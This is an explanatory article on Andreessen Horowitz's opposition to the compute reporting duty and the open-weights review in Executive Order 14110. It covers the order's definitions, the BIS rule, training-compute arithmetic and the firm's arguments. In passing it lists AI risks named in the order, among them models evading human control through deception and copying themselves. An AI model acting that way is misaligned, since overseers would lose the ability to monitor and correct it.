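# Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against the compute reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110

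## What Executive Order 14110 required of AI developers

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on them to the US government. It also ordered a review of models that developers publish for anyone to download. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm usually known as a16z, attacked both measures as threats to startups and open-source software. The firm's founders backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

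*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, nearly all of them instructions to federal agencies. The reporting duties come from section 4.2, which relies on a definition in section 3(k).

### Compute, weights and the definition in section 3(k)

The order's main reporting duty applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training uses data to adjust a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each FLOP is one calculation on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Engineers estimate that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters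 would therefore have to train on roughly 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

Compute is a convenient measure for regulators because a company can calculate it before training starts, while nobody knows what a model can do until it is tested. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block on a later Biden rule for chip exports, calls a compute threshold "a proxy for a model's capabilities".

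The order's review of open-weight models, under section 4.6, was separate from the reporting duty. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. People who work with open models mostly fine-tune them, which means training them further on a comparatively small amount of data. When it announced an investment in the French company Mistral AI, a16z wrote that these developers "generally don't train new models from scratch".

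The order's term for the models that concerned it was "dual-use foundation model". Under section 3(k), such a model

- is trained on broad data and generally uses self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data rather than from labels that people have added;
- has tens of billions of parameters or more;
- can be put to use in many different settings; and
- performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

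The definition gives examples of that last condition: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities. A model must meet every condition, so one with only a few billion parameters falls outside the definition however capable it is.

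### Section 4.2

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, traces the act to the Korean War, when Congress wanted the government to be able to make private industry produce what national defence needed. Section 4.2 used the act's power to gather information, which covers reports and records, as well as studies of what US industry can supply for defence. It did not use the act's best-known powers, which let a president put defence contracts ahead of other orders or pay to expand production.

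Mehra argues that this stretched the act, since disclosure about AI models has little to do with producing or stockpiling goods, but she accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" the authority from the information clause. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made a similar complaint to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at a budget hearing in June 2024, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The Commerce Department argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. That reasoning fits a survey of industrial capacity quite well, but it fits less easily with the wider social harms listed in the order's opening section, such as discrimination and disinformation.

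The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. According to the text in the Federal Register, a company had to report on:

- its current and planned training, including the physical and cyber security protecting the training process;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
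- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, the order's wording required companies to report test results on certain subjects only if they had already run such tests. These subjects included help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and a model's ability to copy itself.

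The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

Section 4.2(b) had Commerce decide which models and clusters these duties covered, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take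 longer because they fall well short of the theoretical speed.

The order required Commerce to update these conditions regularly but did not specify whether to tighten or loosen them. A later secretary could have raised the 10^26 threshold to keep pace with the technology or lowered it to cover more companies.

Section 4.2 required no licence or other approval before a developer above the threshold trained or released a model. It also did not limit a model's size or bar a company from publishing its weights. Officials sometimes implied that the section went further. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview reported by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release, and that "companies need to meet that bar". But the section named no test result that would have obliged a company to hold a model back.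 Startups were not exempt, and whether a small company had to report depended entirely on how much computing it used.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that surveys defence-related industries, put the duty into effect by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the use of the Defense Production Act among the order's completed tasks. On the order's first anniversary, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) recorded that developers had told the department about their red-team results,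 their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. It announced the proposal on 9 September 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which described the January exercise as a "pilot survey". The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, and the public had a month to comment.

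Under the proposal, anyone planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations within the next six months, or planning to acquire a large enough cluster, would email BIS by a fixed date each quarter. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer, and would keep the answers confidential. The questions would cover the subjects in the order and a broader category, added by BIS, for other information relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. After reporting once, a company with nothing further to declare would confirm this each quarter and could stop after seven consecutive confirmations.

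In its proposed rule, BIS kept the 10^26 threshold but raised the networking test for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, and left biological models to a separate survey. It also applied the threshold to individual training runs. The order had applied it to "any model" trained with that much compute, which left some doubt about whether someone who only fine-tuned a very large open model had to report. Under the proposed wording, a fine-tuning run would require a notification only if that run itself used more than 10^26 operations.

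BIS estimated that the rule would apply to "between zero and 15" companies, counting models and clusters together, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. On this basis, the Commerce Department certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities.

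A weakness in that finding is the official standard BIS applied, under which a business is small if it has no more than $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. An AI startup with heavy investment and few sales could meet that standard and still afford a very large training run. BIS also expected the number of respondents to grow as the technology advanced, though it said later changes to the thresholds might limit the growth. Its estimate therefore describes only the situation in September 2024.

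The rule never became final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024, about two months before Trump revoked the order it rested on. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the federal commerce regulations. In July 2026, eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of those regulations, ended part 702 at section 702.6. Companies therefore reported under section 4.2 only through the survey process, which had no permanent regulation behind it.

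### Andreessen Horowitz and its stakes in AI

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009, and a16z's *Who We Are* puts the money it manages at more than $100 billion. Andreessen was an early investor in Facebook and sat on its board. In July 2023, before the order was issued, Fortune (2023) quoted him arguing that large companies were lobbying for burdensome rules to protect themselves from startups and open source, which economists call regulatory capture.

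Two other relevant partners are Martin Casado and Jai Ramaswamy. Casado, a computer scientist with a Stanford doctorate, co-founded the networking company Nicira, in which a16z was the first institutional investor, and became a general partner at a16z in 2016 (Andreessen, 2016, *Martin Casado*). He later fought a California AI safety bill, a campaign that Brice (2024) called a "winning crusade" in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, runs its legal, compliance and government affairs work. According to his a16z biography, he spent more than a decade at the Justice Department, part of it as a white-collar crime prosecutor.

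Critics of the campaign cite the firm's investments in AI companies. When Biden signed the order, a16z already had a stake in Character.AI, which lets users build and talk to chatbots. The firm had led the company's $150 million round in March 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI personalized chatbot service raises $150M at $1B valuation* (2023). It had probably invested in OpenAI as well. ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion* cites an April 2023 TechCrunch report that lists a16z among the investors in a $300 million deal.

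The other two stakes came after the order. On 11 December 2023 the firm's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, announced in *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round of Mistral* (2023) that a16z had led the round. In May 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named a16z among the investors in a $6 billion round.

These interests differed. Mistral's business relied on open weights, so the section 4.6 review clearly mattered to it. The quarterly reports mattered less, because the proposed rule covered people in the United States and entities organised under US law, and Mistral is French. If Andreessen was right that such rules shut out rivals, OpenAI was one of the large developers that would have gained. xAI had the clearest reason of any company in the portfolio to expect a reporting duty, because it planned to spend part of its $6 billion on "advanced infrastructure". That much capital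 also set it apart from the small firms that the reporting rule's opponents said they were defending.

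## The November 2023 letter to Biden and the review of open weights

On 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed the order, Andreessen asked the Senate to leave open-source AI unregulated. He made the request in a written statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings where senators from both parties heard from executives, investors and academics. He worried that a few large corporations would dictate the future of AI, and wanted it shaped instead by "a group of global voices, pooling together diverse insights and ethical frameworks" (quoted in Le 2024, *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*).

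The firm uses "open source" loosely. Software is open source when anyone may read, change and share its source code. An open-weight model often comes without the data and code used to produce it. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a policy paper for a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) acknowledge that the term is disputed and use "open" for the whole range. The distinction matters because much of the firm's case relies on the record of open-source software.

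### The letter and its signatories

On 3 November, four days after Biden signed the order, a16z published an open letter to him. Andreessen and Horowitz signed it, along with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen, and the programmer John Carmack, who had his own AI startup. The Press Herald reported that month that three chief executives had also signed: Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Mensch had a direct commercial interest in how the government treated open weights, and a16z would soon share that interest by investing in Mistral.

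The signatories complained that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was "overly broad" and would cover small companies. They also warned that undue restrictions on open-source AI would reverse a long American policy of supporting open source and harm cybersecurity. In *AI #37*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the letter a great improvement on Andreessen's earlier writing about AI, but objected that it proposed no alternative definition. According to Le, the signatories welcomed a discussion with the administration about rules that would let open-source AI develop.

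### How broad the definition was

The complaint about breadth was partly right. Section 3(k) set no minimum for training compute. It also covered models that people could easily modify for dangerous tasks, but did not specify how easy the modification had to be. A startup with a model of tens of billions of parameters could not have been certain from the text alone whether the definition covered it.

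Some critics read the definition more broadly than its wording allowed. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, linked to the letter at the top of his critique, *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He argued that even inferior language models and the internet already did the things on the order's list of dangers, so everything in existence fitted the definition. But the definition required a high level of performance at tasks posing a serious risk, and its first example was a model that *substantially* lowered the barrier to making weapons. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would find does not obviously meet that test.

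Mowshowitz responded to the complaint by going through the listed dangers and asking which of them the signatories thought a small company should be free to create without reporting its precautions. That is a good question about the list, but it doesn't address the vague wording about modification.

A broad definition did not by itself oblige anyone to report, because the duty applied only above the 10^26 threshold, and every open model then in existence fell well below it. Casado told the Press Herald that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Le added that startups rarely have staff who work only on compliance. Both points hold for startups that have to report, but companies below the threshold did not have to.

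The signatories had more reason to worry about later changes, since Commerce could lower the threshold. Mowshowitz thought the existing reports were easy to provide, but he expected the government to ask for more over time, including actual safety precautions.

However, a new definition would not necessarily have helped small developers, because one that followed capability more closely could have brought in smaller models that section 3(k) left out. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that reviewed open weights, pointed out in its *Recommendations* that the order's parameter count was already out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, was too small to qualify, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Some AI tools for biological design had only hundreds of millions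 of parameters.

### The case for open weights

Casado made the firm's case again on 6 December 2023, at another session of the Senate forum. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) repeats Andreessen's arguments under the heading "Prohibition of Open Source AI". The order did not prohibit open-source AI, so the statement is better read as a case against what might follow.

One argument was about competition. Casado wrote that if regulation left AI to a few large corporations, they could use it to manipulate society or rewrite history, whereas open models would let a worldwide community share in its development. The economic part of this argument has held up well. NTIA accepted that open weights would spread control of the market beyond a few large developers. Ramaswamy and Perault cite later research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average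 prices by more than 70 per cent and saved consumers $25 billion.

Casado also argued that universities depend on open models. Large language models cost too much for most academics to train, and a researcher who can only send questions to a company's model cannot examine its inner workings or alter it. This may be the firm's strongest argument, because it does not depend on a comparison with software. Biden recognised at least part of the problem in the order, which directed the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource to give academics computing power and other resources.

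Casado's remaining argument was that open-source software is safer because thousands or even millions of people "pore over each line" and find flaws that would stay hidden in a closed product. He called this scrutiny "the software world's version of peer review" and said it made overbearing regulation unnecessary.

Programmers can read each other's source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can work out what the model will do by reading them. Researchers call this the "black box" problem. Unless someone has solved it, publishing the weights does not expose a model's flaws in the way that publishing source code exposes a program's.

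### The claim that the "black box" problem was solved

Both Senate statements said this difficulty had been resolved. Casado wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often point to the black box, but that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", though he did not name the advances.

The letter to Biden contained the same claim in slightly different words, so the firm made it three times in about six weeks, and later repeated it in written evidence to the UK Parliament. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, reproduces the passage and traces what happened next. The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of more powerful AI and so are opposed to a16z, but its account relies on the signatories' own words.

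The claim was false. Several researchers publicly rejected it, including Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models. Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that it was untrue. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". According to the site, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have written to either government to correct it.

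Open weights have helped researchers make some progress. If Anyone Builds It describes a demonstration from late 2024 by Transluce, an independent research laboratory, using Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, the model chose 9.11. The researchers found that the most active parts of the network included several they had linked to dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts of the network, the model gave the right answer.

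Outsiders could do this because Meta had published the weights, which supports a more modest version of Casado's argument. But explaining one mistake in a small model took a skilled team and specially built tools, so the work falls far short of showing that the public can check a model for hidden dangers.

Open-weight models also differ from open-source software in how well corrections work. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can issue a corrected version that most users have reason to install. A person who wants a dangerous model has no reason to install a safer one, and can fine-tune the published weights to remove their safeguards. Other developers can still learn from public scrutiny what to fix, but no one can recall a model that is already in circulation.

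### Section 4.6 and the fear of a first step

According to section 4.6 of the order, publishing a model's weights could do a lot for innovation but also carried "substantial security risks", for example because users could strip out the model's safeguards. The section gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. The consultation was to cover the "potential risks, benefits, other implications, and appropriate policy and regulatory approaches", as NTIA quotes the order. The section imposed no requirements on developers and did not authorise Commerce to block a release.

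Ramaswamy and Perault write that the firm was still alarmed because many proposals in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 treated open models as uniquely dangerous. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted licences for advanced AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the Senate that criminals or terrorists could repurpose open models for biological attacks. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton compared publishing the weights of big models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. A government review that opened with a mention of "substantial security risks" could easily have ended in restrictions. In an interview with Axios, *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Horowitz included the order's approach to open source in his charge of regulatory capture.

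Sinofsky saw a precedent in encryption. The US government could not stop people from publishing the research and code, which counted as free speech, but it could treat a finished encryption product as a prohibited munition. He feared that officials would use the dangers listed in section 3(k) to treat open models the same way, and that their developers would have to go to court.

Other supporters of open models were calmer. The day after Biden signed the order, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, computer scientists who also opposed licensing, published *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. They sorted the policies that might affect open models into six groups and looked for each in the order. They concluded that, on balance, the order seemed to be "good news for those who favor openness in AI".

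Their main reason was that the order required no licences and did not make developers liable for what other people did with their models. They argued that serious liability of that kind would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because a developer cannot control a model after its release. They also approved of measures that protected likely targets instead of restricting AI, such as more careful customer screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Other provisions promoted competition and paid for academic research.

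Narayanan and colleagues shared one of the firm's worries, that the government might use the reports on large training runs as "a stepping stone" to licensing. They also noted that the order made no exception for open models. But they thought much depended on how the agencies carried out the order, and they judged it by what it required at the time, while the letter's signatories put more weight on what officials might do with it later.

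### What NTIA found

NTIA published its report at the end of July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were "currently appropriate" or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting some of them later.

The agency based this on marginal risk, the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to that already posed by closed models and other technology. If a closed model or an ordinary search gives someone the same help with a cyberattack, an open model adds little danger. NTIA also warned that a ban would deprive researchers of evidence about the risks and benefits of open models, which they gather by using them.

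Ramaswamy and Perault credit this outcome to the "collective input" the agency received from the public. They mention no comment from a16z in their account of the review, and it is unclear whether the firm contributed.

They say NTIA concluded that the government should watch open models but not restrict them, although elsewhere they add "in the short term". NTIA's recommendations were more conditional than the first summary suggests. Officials were to list specific risks, choose warning signs for each, and set levels at which the government would consider acting. The possible responses included requiring a licence before release, restricting a model to hosted servers, and banning its distribution completely. NTIA thought such restrictions should require significant evidence of risk, because they would place a heavy burden on developers.

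NTIA wanted officials to measure what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new capability appearing in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open one. Restrictions work best during that interval, because a capability may be impossible to withdraw once an open model has it. The agency proposed that the government encourage audits of some closed models, and require them where it had the authority, because those models' abilities would show what open models were likely to do next.

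NTIA's findings are hard to reconcile with a16z's opposition to the order's reporting duty. The firm welcomed NTIA's finding that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but NTIA also found that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. Reports from developers of the largest models were one way to improve that ability. Without them, officials would have less warning of real dangers and less evidence to dismiss exaggerated ones.

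The Biden administration never restricted open weights. In January 2025, in the administration's last days, BIS left them out of its new export rule for advanced AI because it judged that their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as Ramaswamy and Perault report.

They nevertheless argue that the review did harm, because uncertainty about regulation probably discouraged American developers from releasing open models and so helped China take the lead. They say that 80 per cent of developers who build on open models use Chinese tools, and that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, passed 700 million downloads in January 2026.

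These figures show how popular Chinese models have become, but they are little evidence of the cause. Ramaswamy and Perault name no American company that held back a model because of the review, and Meta released Llama 3 while the review was under way. They also blame several things, including the senators' licensing proposal and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. Some developers may well have hesitated, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to the order.

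### The firm's position in 2026

The firm still held its view of the order in August 2025, when it presented *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), a recorded discussion, as the story of a shift away from "executive orders that chilled innovation". It also complained there that people had wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk. Hinton had made a similar comparison, but the order did not. It addressed whether a particular model could help someone build nuclear weapons.

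The firm's demands have grown since 2023, when it asked the government to leave open source alone. Ramaswamy and Perault want the government to actively support it by funding research, providing startups with cheap computing power, and giving open models a fair chance in government purchasing. They want the law to punish people who use AI to cause harm, but not to hold developers of open models liable for misuse. They also ask policymakers to "ban the bans", including indirect ones. For example, a law that made developers withdraw a licence would in effect outlaw open source, because open-source licences are irrevocable.

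On disclosure, their position is closer to Biden's policy than the firm's earlier complaints suggest. They write that where lawmakers require transparency, the duty should usually fall on the company that originally trained the model, because those who build on it may not have the information. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 worked in much the same way, since it didn't cover ordinary fine-tuning.

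On 24 July 2026 a16z and 24 other organisations signed a public letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Washington was then debating limits on Chinese open-weight models. Replit and Mistral, whose chief executives had signed the 2023 letter, took part again, as did Meta. Microsoft also signed, although in 2023 its president had supported licensing and critics of regulation had counted it among the large companies trying to shut out competitors. OpenAI added its name later, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

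The new letter is more careful about safety than the one to Biden. Its signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights once they are released and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This is close to the concern behind section 4.6. They still argue that outside scrutiny makes AI safer, but they now describe researchers examining how models behave and developing safeguards, and do not claim that anyone has solved the black box problem. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

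Amodei disputed part of this. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely." He opposed a ban on open models, calling it protectionist and ineffective, but wanted stronger safety testing for all models, open and closed.

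## The objection to the 10^26 threshold

Andreessen Horowitz's partners made their case against the threshold piecemeal between November 2023 and January 2026, in interviews, a letter about a California bill and a podcast. They argued that reporting would burden startups and favour large firms, that the threshold was too hard to enforce, and that such numbers were arbitrary and would shift. They also argued that government should regulate the use of AI rather than its development. Much of this case depends on what it takes to reach 10^26 operations.

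### What it takes to reach 10^26

Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the family that Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations,

which is less than 1 per cent of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, released a year later, learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same sum gives 3.8 × 10^25, or 38 per cent.

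Training a model with 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A company that wanted to finish in three months would need about 32,000 chips running continuously.

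In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated half that figure, $69 million, because he assumed 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. He then added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $104 million. The same allowance would raise the 16-bit estimate to $208 million. Clark thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single large run.

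Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models, has estimated the training compute of most well-known models. The figures in the table are Epoch's, except the one for Llama 2, which comes from the calculation above.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
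| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true number could be as low as 5 × 10^25. The case for Grok-3 is firmer, and Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names it as the first model in its data to pass 10^26. Grok-3 came out about a month after Trump revoked the order, so by these estimates no developer released a model above the threshold while the order was in force. However, the order covered training as well as finished models, and much of Grok-3's training must have taken place before the revocation.

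The first developer known to have crossed the line was therefore a company in a16z's own portfolio.

### The burden on startups and the charge of capture

In November 2023, Casado complained that reporting would make development harder and more expensive for startups in general. In the same Press Herald article, Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, raised the competitive objection more sharply, warning against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". Horowitz went further in February 2024, telling Axios after a week of meetings with lawmakers and White House officials that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

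The suspicion had some basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to Congress in favour of licensing and met dozens of lawmakers, while the firms that now objected had mostly stayed away. Horowitz conceded the absence: "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round".

But large firms' lobbying doesn't show that this rule served them. Altman wanted licences, which the order didn't require. The reporting duty applied to companies that spent more than about $100 million on a training run, which in 2023 meant the companies that a16z accused of writing the rules. BIS later estimated that reporting would take each company about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

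The rule could still have burdened a new company trying to catch up with the leaders, such as xAI, founded in 2023. But two months of paperwork seems unlikely to have held back a company with $6 billion to spend. The burden would have been greater for a startup that raised $150 million and put nearly all of it into one model, though even that startup would have spent far more on chips than on reports.

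Critics had a better reason to worry about fine-tuning, which far more companies do. In the Washington Examiner's *Biden's AI executive order slams small entities* (2023), the software engineer Dylan Dean pointed out that the order didn't say whether the count of operations was cumulative, so the original developer's operations might count toward a fine-tuner's total. BIS later proposed to close this gap.

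In practice, nobody had to report because of the gap. Dean named Llama 2 and Mistral 7B as the models small businesses relied on, and anyone starting from Llama 2 70B would have had to add more than a hundred times its original training compute to reach 10^26. A fine-tuner starting from Llama 3.1 405B would still have needed another 6.2 × 10^25 operations, well over what Meta used to train the model. The cumulative reading would have mattered only once somebody published the weights of a model already near or above the threshold.

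### Whether the government could enforce it

Horowitz also told Axios that the threshold was too difficult to enforce, though the article gives no reason for this. He proposed instead to authenticate content with a digital key and thousands of validators, so that nobody had to trust a particular company or administration. That might help people recognise a forged video, but the government couldn't use it to find out who was training a model that could find flaws in its networks.

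A developer can easily measure its own training compute because it has to book and pay for the chips, but this is harder for outsiders. When a company publishes no details, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method against models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates this rough can't show whether a company has slightly exceeded the threshold without reporting it.

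The order's separate duty to report large clusters would have been of limited help. It applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 theoretical operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The 32,000 chips that could reach 10^26 operations in three months have less than a third of that capacity, so a company could have trained a reportable model on a cluster it did not have to report.

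The order also set its threshold in "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision. An 8-bit operation counted the same as a 16-bit one, although it does less work and costs about half as much. A developer could lower its count somewhat by using the 16-bit format.

Enforcement rested mainly on companies' own declarations, backed by the government's power to demand records. This was a weakness, but a limited one, because the government expected to hear from 15 companies at most. They were prominent firms with many employees, and newspapers tended to report their plans to buy tens of thousands of chips.

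### Regulating use instead of development

The firm's most general argument, that the law should regulate how AI is used and not how it is developed, would apply to any threshold. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, compares AI to computers. No single law regulates how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. He discussed the idea with Ramaswamy and Casado in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), an episode of the firm's podcast.

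Ramaswamy called Biden's order "the big eye opener". He said its "flops thresholds" hinted at regulating "fundamental math and computing power", which broke with the way the United States had always treated software. He gave the example of malware, which is not in itself a crime to write, because security testers use the same techniques to find weaknesses in their own systems, but is a crime to use to break into somebody else's computer. He thought good and bad purposes were just as hard to tell apart inside a model, and that other countries would develop the mathematics anyway because it was relatively simple.

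Casado's version of the objection concerned AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He cited Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, for the view that the size of this risk remained an open research question. Until someone answered it, he argued, legislators couldn't know whether a rule would catch the dangerous cases or make matters worse. He also thought that rules on development invite loopholes, because they have to describe the system being built and no definition of AI has lasted. He would, however, accept a rule against a method of development if someone showed that the method itself was dangerous.

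This is a serious argument against licences and bans. Legislators who restrict a technology before they understand it can easily restrict the wrong thing, and the history of internet policy supports Casado. The argument is much weaker against section 4.2, because a reporting requirement does not restrict mathematics and produces the sort of evidence Casado said was missing. Narayanan and colleagues shared his doubts about judging models in advance, but thought the reports taken together could help the government better understand the risks.

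The malware comparison also has a limit. Punishing misuse works when the authorities can find the culprit and the damage is bearable. Fraud usually meets both conditions, but a biological attack, the kind of danger the order's definition addressed, may meet neither.

The broad wording of section 3(k) left more room for loopholes than the threshold did because 10^26 operations, whatever its faults as a threshold, doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AI.

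### Arbitrary and shifting thresholds

The firm wrote about thresholds in most detail when it opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It required far more of developers than Biden's order did, including outside audits, the means to shut a model down, and statements about risk signed under penalty of perjury. In a letter of 2 August 2024 to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the bill's thresholds "arbitrary and shifting".

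The letter's section on thresholds objects to the $100 million figure and doesn't discuss the 10^26 one. It claims that even early-stage AI startups routinely have training costs above $100 million, and cites as evidence that many startups, including several in the firm's portfolio, had raised well over that amount. But the bill counted the cost of training each model, which is different from a company's total funding.

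The letter then counts at least three existing models above a lower figure in the bill, 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. This was a mistake, because the lower figure applied to compute used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, whereas those three totals were for training from scratch. By public estimates, no model had yet passed 10^26, so there was no covered model to fine-tune.

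The firm's argument about the future was stronger. It recalled the American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone, and predicted that cheaper computing would soon bring many startups under the bill. A fixed threshold would reach ordinary startups eventually, but "soon" was an exaggeration. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 4.6-fold a year, mostly because spending on them has grown about threefold a year. Better chips and longer training runs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Even if all of that came from cheaper computing, a run that cost $139 million in 2023 would still cost about $18 million in 2028.

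In 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. It warned that regulators would have to raise their thresholds or handle the growing number of models.

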